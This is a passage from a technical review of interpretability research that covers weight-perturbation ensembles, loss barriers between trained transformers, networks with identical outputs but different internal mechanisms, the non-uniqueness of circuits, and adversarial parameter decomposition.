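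Their explanation is that pretraining minimises an average loss over many tasks, so this average can be flat around the final weights even if accuracy on each task rises in some directions and falls in others. In a small experiment, a network was trained to continue many kinds of curve, and networks with nearby weights continued the same curve in many different ways. This did not happen when the network was trained only on straight lines.

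To exploit the effect, Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, scored each on a small set of examples, and had the best 50 vote on every new question. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Some of the method's gains came only from better formatting. For a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points came from correct answers that had been in the wrong format, and 12.3 from answers that had been wrong.

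#### Random noise on the output scores

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned whether they reveal anything about the weights. They first altered less of the network. On Countdown, the voting method raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 66.6% to 90.8%, and altering a single layer still gave much of that gain. They then stopped altering the weights altogether. Each copy was now the same frozen model with a random number added to the score of every token in its vocabulary:

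$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\,\epsilon_i .$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of the model's scores, $\epsilon_i$ is the random list for copy $i$, and $\sigma$ scales that random list. The random list stays the same at every position and for every question, so each copy has a lasting bias towards some words and against others. With $\sigma = 2$, drawing $+1$ multiplies a token's odds relative to a token that draws 0 by about 7. The selection and voting steps did not change.

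Adding noise to the scores worked about as well as adding it to the weights. With equal budgets, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of four models and seven tasks. Noise on the scores was significantly better in three cases, all on reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in three, all on other tasks. Sampling 50 answers from the original model and taking a vote gave much of the benefit for the strongest model, but less for weaker ones, whose unselected answers were often unreliable. On a chemistry benchmark, both kinds of noise left three models at exactly 31.9%, the score for always giving the most common answer.

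The supposed experts also gained little individually. On Countdown, the best single altered model gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. In a test on 200 new puzzles, selected models averaged 69.7% and randomly chosen ones 69.4%, against 67.7% for the original. The selected weight changes also did not point in similar directions. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting are enough to produce the gains. They do not rule out useful structure around the weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. Still, a higher benchmark score after a random weight change is weak evidence that the change has uncovered a mechanism for the task.

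#### Constant shifts inside the network

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give an account in which some single experts are real. They froze 18 language models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the activations at every position for every input. This shift raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains many more parameters. They infer that the original model already has the ability and the shift only brings it out.

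A random weight change could sometimes have the same effect by chance. To test this, researchers drew 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of examples and checked them on another. On school mathematics problems, at least one of the 20 also improved results on the second set in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of them did. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, the researchers also measured how far the weight change learned in training could be scaled or rotated before it stopped working. The random search found no change that worked where this range was narrowest, and found one in 17% of cases where it was widest. On this account, the improvement comes from abilities that the rest of the network already has, and the changed weights need not store anything specific to the task.

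## Whether networks with the same outputs work in the same way

A small random change to the weights leaves most of a network's internal workings in place. Two networks trained separately have no such common basis, and they may reach the same answers by different procedures. If they do, an account of how one of them works can be wrong about the other. "The same network" can mean three things:

- Two networks are equal up to a symmetry if a change such as reordering neurons turns one parameter vector into the other.
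- They are connected if a path in parameter space joins them and every network on the path performs equally well.
- They agree in output if they give the same answers on a stated set of inputs.

Equality up to a symmetry is the strongest of these. It guarantees the same output on every input and, apart from labels and coordinates, the same computation. A connection between two networks guarantees much less. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal in the data, every network on the straight line from $(1,1)$ to $(101,-99)$ gives the same outputs on the data, but the networks at the two ends give different outputs on the input $(1,0)$. Networks with the same outputs are not always connected by a straight line, either. Konda's elliptic-curve transformers almost always gave the same outputs, but averaging two of them could produce a network that did worse than guessing.

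### Loss barriers

Researchers measure connection by the loss barrier. Tran and colleagues define it for two parameter vectors $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ as

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \sup_{t\in[0,1}]\Big[L\big(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B\big) - tL(\theta_A) - (1-t)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of a weighted average of the two networks. The other two terms subtract the average of their separate losses, using the same weights. If two language models have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 nats per token and the model halfway between them has a loss of 2.5, the gap at that point is 0.4 nats. The barrier is the largest such gap on the line between the two networks. When the barrier is close to zero and the two networks perform about equally well, the networks are linearly mode connected.

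Even a network and a reordered copy of itself can have a high barrier between them. The network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

computes $y = x$ with two neurons. The first has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. If the neurons swap places, each weight is averaged with its own negative at the midpoint, so all four weights are zero there and the network outputs nothing. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared error at the midpoint is 1/3, although both ends are perfect. Swapping the neurons of one copy back before averaging removes the barrier completely.

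### Matching the neurons first

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) gives a short history of the field. In 2018, two groups found that curved paths of low loss join separately trained networks. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found straight low-loss paths between networks that started from the same partly trained network and were then trained on the data in different random orders. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that straight low-loss paths join most pairs of trained networks once their neurons are in the right order. A 2024 proof by Ferbach and colleagues supports this for wide networks with one hidden layer.

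One can find the right order by comparing the neurons' activations on the same data or by comparing their weights. Weight matching looks for the order that makes the two networks' weight matrices as similar as possible. The exact problem is too hard for a deep network, because the best order in one layer depends on the order in the next. But finding the best order for one layer while its neighbours are held fixed is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve quickly, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly, reordering one at a time. A third method, learned matching, trains the symmetry transformation by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network.

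Attention heads need two steps. To decide which head of network A corresponds to which head of network B, Tran and colleagues compare products that do not depend on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates. Apart from a small correction for the softmax, the cost of pairing head $i$ with head $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \|M_i^A - M_j^B\|^2 + \|N_i^A - N_j^B\|^2, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K,\quad N = W_O W_V.$$

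The second step aligns the separate matrices inside each pair of heads. It is necessary because the matrices are averaged separately, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of two products. In small transformers with four heads per layer, where only the first attention layer differed, matching the heads alone left 41% to 96% of the barrier, and adding the second step left 7% to 12%.

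#### Where barriers vanish

Reordering neurons was enough to connect simple networks and, under certain conditions, some image classifiers, but not transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) added rotations of the residual stream and learned how to match the two networks. They reported the first straight paths with low or zero loss barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models.

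Tran and colleagues tested connection by resetting parts of a trained transformer to random values and retraining only them, several times with different seeds. When they reset the first attention layer, the first transformer layer or all attention layers, the barriers vanished after matching, with one exception on the image dataset ImageNet. This is a fairly easy test, because each retrained part has to produce signals that work with the frozen layers. When they retrained the whole model, the barriers vanished on small datasets but remained on ImageNet and three large text datasets, whatever head order or seed they tried.

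Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, got much further with learned matching. They took pairs of published models with the same architecture, and trained symmetry transformations on both models of a pair instead of only one. The table gives barriers in nats per token on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | No matching | Weight matching | Learned, one model transformed | Learned, both transformed |
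|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | not reported | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | not reported | 1.53 |

Weight matching hardly helped and sometimes made the barrier worse. This may explain why Tran and colleagues, who used it, found no connection on large datasets. A barrier of 0.18 nats means perplexity is about 20% higher than expected. OLMo-7B's barrier of 1.53 nats multiplies perplexity by 4.6, so scale alone does not guarantee a connection.

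A measured barrier is only an upper limit on the barrier under the best matching. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one, yet transforming both gave lower barriers, presumably because the search was easier. Tran and colleagues point out that failure is therefore hard to establish, because doing so would require a complete list of a deep model's symmetries and a proof that the algorithm had found the best matching.

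The low barriers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Li and Shen trained the transformations on the same kind of text that they used to measure the barrier. Near the ends of the Pythia-6.9B path, the averaged model had a perplexity of about 9.7, while the original models had about 13. Symmetry transformations cannot improve the original models, so the training had probably fitted the averaged models to Wikipedia text. The averaged models did badly on other tasks. At the midpoint of its path, the averaged Pythia-410M model answered 60% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for the original.

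Li and Shen's results do not support their conclusion that large models are symmetry-related versions of one another. If a symmetry did relate two models, ideal matching would make their weights identical, and any average of the two would have those same weights. A low barrier shows that the matched models can be averaged without greatly worsening performance on the tested text. They may still differ in how they handle other text.

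### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of networks with the same outputs but different internals. Its networks each draw a single image. Each network takes in a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour on the pixel grid. The activations of any hidden neuron also form an image, so one can see what each neuron contributes.

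One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, from 15 at a time, as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and occasionally added neurons. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, but after many generations one line of images produced a nearly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

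The networks differ a great deal internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides become symmetric only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network computes the two halves separately when one computation could serve both, and entangled because the pieces interfere with one another.

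Sweeping a single weight through a range of values makes the difference between the networks visible in the output. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every sweep distorts the picture without any recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, but they released all the others.

Rescaling neurons could not explain such a difference. In $f(x) = abx$, sweeping $a$ produces multiples of $x$ whether the sweep starts from $(1,1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$. Rescaling changes how quickly the sweep passes through these functions but not which functions it reaches. A more serious objection is that the trained network may have an equally orderly representation spread over many neurons, which would be hidden when looking at one neuron or one weight at a time. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined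 the main directions of variation in the activations and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull still lost its shape, and the evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways.

#### From skulls to language models

The skull example proves that networks can behave identically on all the inputs considered and still be organised differently inside. It also shows that a network's present behaviour does not include how it would behave after a small change to its weights. Anyone who wants to edit a model or train it further therefore has a practical reason to care which kind of network it is.

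The toy network is weak evidence of how often large models resemble the trained skull. A network that only has to draw one image, and has enough weights to draw both halves separately, gains nothing by reusing a computation. A language model has to handle far more cases with a limited number of weights, so it is under more pressure to reuse what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether the fracture disappears, but they did not run this experiment. The evolved network is also a special case, since people selected it over many generations. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the fracture. In a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger networks when it had to reach a fixed target image.

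Kumar and colleagues cite inconsistent answers as direct evidence on language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. It may have had separate procedures for adding stationery and animals, or one procedure that received worse information about the animals. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether it had one procedure or two good ones.

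### Weights, dynamics and unfamiliar inputs

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied variation across many training runs. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its hidden activations back into itself:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b).$$

Huang and Rajan trained 3,400 such networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values after a delay, producing sine waves and keeping track of a position. All networks for a task reached about the same error in training. Huang and Rajan then compared the networks' weights by measuring the distance between the matrices $W_h$ after allowing for reordered neurons. They compared the dynamics by looking at how the hidden activations evolve over time, and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by using sequences twice as long as those in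 training.

| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Feature learning here means that training changes the network's internal activations instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The researchers held the strength of feature learning constant when they compared networks of different sizes.

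A harder task can be solved in fewer ways, which is consistent with the networks' dynamics being more similar. Huang and Rajan suggest that the weights nevertheless differ more because solutions to a harder task may occupy thinner slices of a space with more relevant dimensions, and because the weights of networks that learn features change more from their random initial values. Some of the measured distance may also be spurious. Reversing the signs of tanh neurons, like reordering them, can produce an equivalent network, so a measure that corrects only for order can count equivalent networks as different. This does not obviously explain why the distance grows with task difficulty.

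The most important result for an interpreter is that stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the trained task but their behaviour on longer sequences less alike. An interpreter who finds the same internal activity in two networks on familiar inputs therefore cannot conclude that they will generalise in the same way. Huang and Rajan hypothesise that strong feature learning overfits the training task.

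### Several circuits in one network

Even a single network can appear to have several mechanisms for the same behaviour. Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons or larger components and their connections that still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is removed or replaced. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They call two explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

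Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could try every circuit, and they found 85 that gave the correct output on all the test data when run on their own. They then counted the ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. For instance, a network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps.

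They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested for it with an intervention, replacing the activations of a group of neurons with the values from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements in the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

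The raw counts exaggerate the problem. A network with six hidden neurons has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits must overlap. XOR also has only four different inputs apart from noise, which limits how well the tests can tell circuits apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But increasing the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

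#### Circuits in pretrained language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. The main task was to continue sentences like "After Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ann". They found a circuit by training a switch for every connection, then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one on every test sentence.

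Chen and colleagues' own results complicate their conclusion that several separate mechanisms for the task are active side by side. Deleting the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the remaining network chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. An independent copy should have kept working. Either the few connections the circuits share are essential to both, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

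Some evidence supports the first possibility. A circuit of three connections chose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing these connections from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers barred the search from using them, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. However, when the researchers treated sentences with different name orders as separate tasks, they found good circuits without the three connections, so these connections are not essential to every version of the task.

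The test for success was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare this kind of goal with a stricter one, in which the circuit had to match the model's full output probabilities. With the stricter goal, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Some of the variety therefore arises because the circuits only have to reproduce a small part of what the model does.

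*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Five Pythia models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the text. The study varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from the models. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. These differences could be taken to mean that the models process rare and common words differently.

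The follow-up tests gave no reliable evidence that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections found for only one frequency range also helped on the others. In all models except the smallest, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were interchangeable between rare and common words. Repeating the extraction on words from the same range also gave different circuits, so much of the variation comes from the search method. As a check, the same tests detected the difference between two rules that small transformers had been trained to follow depending on a cue. The tests cannot rule out very small differences, or differences inside a component.

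Findings about circuits also depend on the size of the units they are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers are consistent from one example to the next but not specific to a task. Deleting one task's circuit hurts performance on an unrelated task about as much as deleting that task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

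### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by changing the whole group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is needed, using two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of twelve influential MLP neurons while the model answered the first step alone, then copied them into the run on the full question. The answer often flipped from Scar to Simba, whereas copying activations from twelve random neurons never flipped it.

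Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. The whole group was rarely necessary. In the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, and seven and eight in the others. In many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
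|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A flip here means the model scores Simba's first token above Scar's. Yavuz did not check the disjoint subsets by letting the model write out an answer.

Two disjoint subsets of neurons that each flip the answer can belong to the same mechanism. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 points and each of the twelve neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Any five neurons then flip the answer, so two separate groups of five both succeed. If the lead is 4 points, a flip takes nine neurons, and two groups of nine out of twelve must overlap. Only the model's initial confidence differs between the two cases. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because the neurons' effects were close to additive and disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 questions where the lead was below 4 points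 but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, and the models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so this pattern needs a larger test.

### Duplicated mechanisms and redundant parameters

A mechanism is duplicated if two parts of a network can each do the same job. A network can have redundant parameters without having a duplicated mechanism. For example, $f(x) = abx$ has a redundant direction, but setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. The function $f(x) = (a + b - ab)x$, based on Ji and colleagues' example of mutual backup, does have a duplicated mechanism at $a = b = 1$, because setting either weight alone to zero leaves the output unchanged.

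Duplicated mechanisms can also exist where neither copy's weights are free to change. Suppose two attention heads each add 4 to the correct token's lead in score over its only rival. Together they give the correct token a probability of 99.97%. Removing one head lowers the probability to 98.2%. The model's top answer stays the same, so one head is dispensable by that measure, but both heads matter when measured by behavioural loss because the output probabilities change.

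Copies can contribute to the output in different ways. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 has backup heads, which do little in normal use but supply the name when the usual heads are removed. McGrath and colleagues later described the same kind of compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect. By contrast, the two heads in the example above both contribute all the time. In the trained skull network, similar computations handle different inputs, one for the left half of the picture and one for the right.

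These differences affect what an ablation can reveal. Removing one of two backups has no visible effect, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Removing half of a fractured mechanism affects only the inputs that use that half. Engineers who want to delete a behaviour have to find every copy. A description of a network can leave out a redundant direction without losing anything, but if it leaves out a duplicate, readers can't predict what happens when the other copy fails.

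### Does behaviour leave the mechanism undetermined?

These findings support an argument against reading a unique mechanism off a network. One can state it in six steps:

1. Behavioural evidence consists of a network's outputs on various inputs.
2. Networks with different internal procedures can give the same outputs, even on every input.
3. Behavioural evidence therefore cannot establish which procedure a network uses.
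4. Researchers who look inside a network accept an explanation if it passes certain tests.
5. Incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the same tests.
6. Passing the tests therefore does not establish that an explanation is the right one.

The first half of the argument is sound, since the skull networks are a good example of step 2 and step 3 follows. But that conclusion limits only people who cannot see or change the network's internals. Anyone who can sweep a weight can immediately tell the two skull networks apart. When two candidates agree only on a data set, new inputs can also separate them. For example, the input $(1,0)$ separates the weights $(1,1)$ from $(101,-99)$.

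Step 5 is true of the tests used by Méloux and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. How much it matters depends on how strict the tests are, because the number of acceptable explanations fell when a network had to perform more tasks or a circuit had to match more of the output. Transfer tests can show that two circuits that look different are the same mechanism.

However, interventions do not settle every case, since all 159 placements in the XOR network passed an intervention test. According to Méloux and colleagues, they all passed because the test checks only the neurons to which the explanation assigns a role. They suggest a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since a difference of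 one neuron is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state it never normally enters. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting twelve neurons to zero reduced a model's lead for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The twelve neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect, even though the zeroing result had looked like evidence that they held information about the city.

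If two explanations predict the same result for every input and every intervention, it is hard to see how they differ in substance. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But nobody can test every input and intervention in a large model, and two explanations that have matched so far may still make different predictions about the next case. Researchers can at least check whether their method gives consistent results, for example by rerunning it with a different random seed.

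## Splitting the parameters into the parts that each input uses

A network has far more redundant directions on any single input than on its data as a whole. The small transformer of Bushnaq and colleagues outputs only 50,277 probabilities at each position in a text, so to first order, at least 99.8% of the 28 million dimensions of its weight matrices have no effect on the output at that position. The output at other positions depends on other directions.

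*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) uses this redundancy to look for mechanisms. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the network's output only on texts that require the fact. Braun and colleagues therefore try to write the whole parameter vector as a sum of such vectors, which they call parameter components, so that each input needs only a few of them.

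A network with two weights shows what this involves. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 5x_1 + x_2$, and let the data contain only the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The outputs are 6 and 4, which fix both weights, so no direction is redundant on the data as a whole. But the weights split into

$$(5, 1) = (3, 3) + (2, -2).$$

On $(1,1)$, the first component gives 6 and the second gives 0. On $(1,-1)$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 4. Each input needs only one component, and each component uses both weights. If we instead split the vector weight by weight, into $(5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both inputs need both parts.

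### From attributions to random ablation

A network's parameter vector can be split into components in many ways, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements. The components must sum to the network's parameters, each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. Components that meet these requirements should give the shortest description of what the network does on each input.

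Attribution-based parameter decomposition starts with a fixed number of components, each as long as the whole parameter vector. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours components with low-rank matrices, which read from and write to few directions.

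They tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Since usually only a few inputs are active, the natural decomposition has five components, each holding the weights for one input. Standard matrix factorisation cannot find these, because a matrix of rank 2 has only two singular directions. The new method found all five components. Their directions were almost exactly right, but they were about 11% too short.

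The method had three drawbacks that ruled out its use on larger models. Splitting the small transformer's weight matrices into 10,000 full-length components would require storing about 280 billion numbers. The researcher also had to choose $k$ in advance, and the results were sensitive to that choice. Finally, gradients can badly underestimate a component's importance, for example when a softmax is so saturated that small changes no longer affect it.

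Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed all three. They split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

Each piece reads from the direction $V_c$ in the incoming activations and writes to the direction $U_c$. For a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 3,072, a piece takes 3,840 numbers to store, instead of the 2.4 million in a full matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can represent mechanisms in superposition. A mechanism that needs several ranks or several layers is split across several pieces, which researchers have to group afterwards. The K-FAC directions that Merullo and colleagues ranked also have rank one, but their ranking uses curvature averaged over inputs, whereas here a piece's importance depends on the input.

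To replace $k$ and the gradients, they trained a small extra network for each piece to predict its importance $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. They then multiplied the piece by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. Training requires the masked network to match the original's output, while a penalty pushes every importance towards zero. The importance of a piece can therefore stay low only where the network tolerates its partial or complete removal.

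On the toy network with five inputs, the stochastic method found pieces of almost exactly the right length. It also overturned an earlier result on a network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. The attribution-based method had split that network's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network uses together on nearly every input, so they count as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues blame the earlier split on a bad choice of $k$. They admit that they had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, so a wrong decomposition could look convincing even in a toy network.

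### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

Testing whether a network needs certain components by removing all the supposedly unneeded ones together can miss components that matter, because their effects can cancel. Suppose that on some input, component A adds 5 to the output, component B subtracts 5, and the rest of the network contributes 1. Removing A and B together leaves the output at 1, so both would pass as unimportant, even though removing A alone changes the output to −4 and removing B alone changes it to 6.

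In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the output stay the same when one removes any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly. They give an extreme example of what this rules out. For every training input, one could invent a component that produces the right output on that input and declare it important only there. One more component, never important, would make the components add up to the network's parameters. This decomposition passes the test of removing all the unneeded components at once, but it is just a lookup table and doesn't show how the network works. It fails the stricter test because leaving some of the other invented components on would change the output.

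The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together must still give the right output on both.

There are too many combinations of pieces to test them all, and random masks can miss the worst ones. Suppose 100 pieces are supposedly unneeded, but half of them add 0.1 to the output and half subtract 0.1. Their total contribution is zero when all are on or all are off, and typically about 0.3 in size under random masks. But keeping the positive ones and removing the negative ones shifts the output by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model using random masks alone, they could find masks that made its predictions worse than chance. They therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the masks to do as much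 damage as possible.

An adversary with complete freedom to choose masks would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, many unused circuits still add a little noise to the output, and this noise normally cancels. The 100 pieces could be such circuits. An adversary that tailors its masks to one input could select noise of one sign, so that it adds up and makes every piece look important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. Random noise differs between texts, so shared masks mainly expose systematic faults.

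### The adversarial algorithm

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to all 24 weight matrices of their transformer. Each matrix is an exact sum of its pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta .$$

The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance zero, so the adversary may remove it or keep it. A single transformer now predicts the importance of all the pieces at every position, using the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices. Training adjusts the pieces and this importance network together to minimise

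$$\tfrac12 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{few}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_3 \|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The first term is the KL divergence of the masked network's predictions from the original network's under adversarial masks, and the second is the same divergence under random masks. Each step masks a random selection of the matrices. The adversary keeps its masks from one batch to the next and improves them three times per batch. Because each batch contains different texts, it cannot tailor the masks closely to any one text. The last term keeps the remainder small.

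The term $L_{\text{few}}$ adds up $g_c^{\,p}$ over all pieces and averages the sum over positions. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4. At $p = 2$, an importance of 0.1 adds 1% as much to the penalty as an importance of 1, but at $p = 0.4$ it adds 40% as much. The penalty on small importances is therefore light at first, and later the term comes close to counting the pieces in use.

This count gives no reason to separate two mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers, in pieces that seemed to do one job when the incoming signal was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. They therefore added a penalty on frequently used pieces. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over the positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

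$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

One piece that is fully important at 1,000 positions has a penalty of about 9,970. Two pieces that are each fully important at 500 positions together have a penalty of about 8,970, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty, although $L_{\text{few}}$ is the same in both cases. The paper also uses coding theory to justify the penalty, arguing that frequently used pieces need more precise numbers because their errors affect more predictions.

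The exact symmetries do not interfere with this method. If we insert an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ between queries and keys, a query piece $UV^\top$ becomes $(\Lambda U)V^\top$, which still has rank one, and every masked network still computes the same function. A good decomposition of one network therefore gives an equally good decomposition of every equivalent network. Only the penalty on the remainder $\Delta$ depends on the raw weights, and it matters little when $\Delta$ is small.

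### Results on the small transformer

Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 38,912 pieces, and it used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at a given position, or about 2% of those in use. These 205 pieces contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the number of weights in the 24 matrices. The full set of 38,912 pieces contains about 121 million numbers, four times as many as the weights it describes, so the method reduces the count only when each input is considered separately.

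How well the pieces reproduce the original network depends on which pieces are on. The last column shows how far into training the original network was when it had the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss in nats per token | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
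| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

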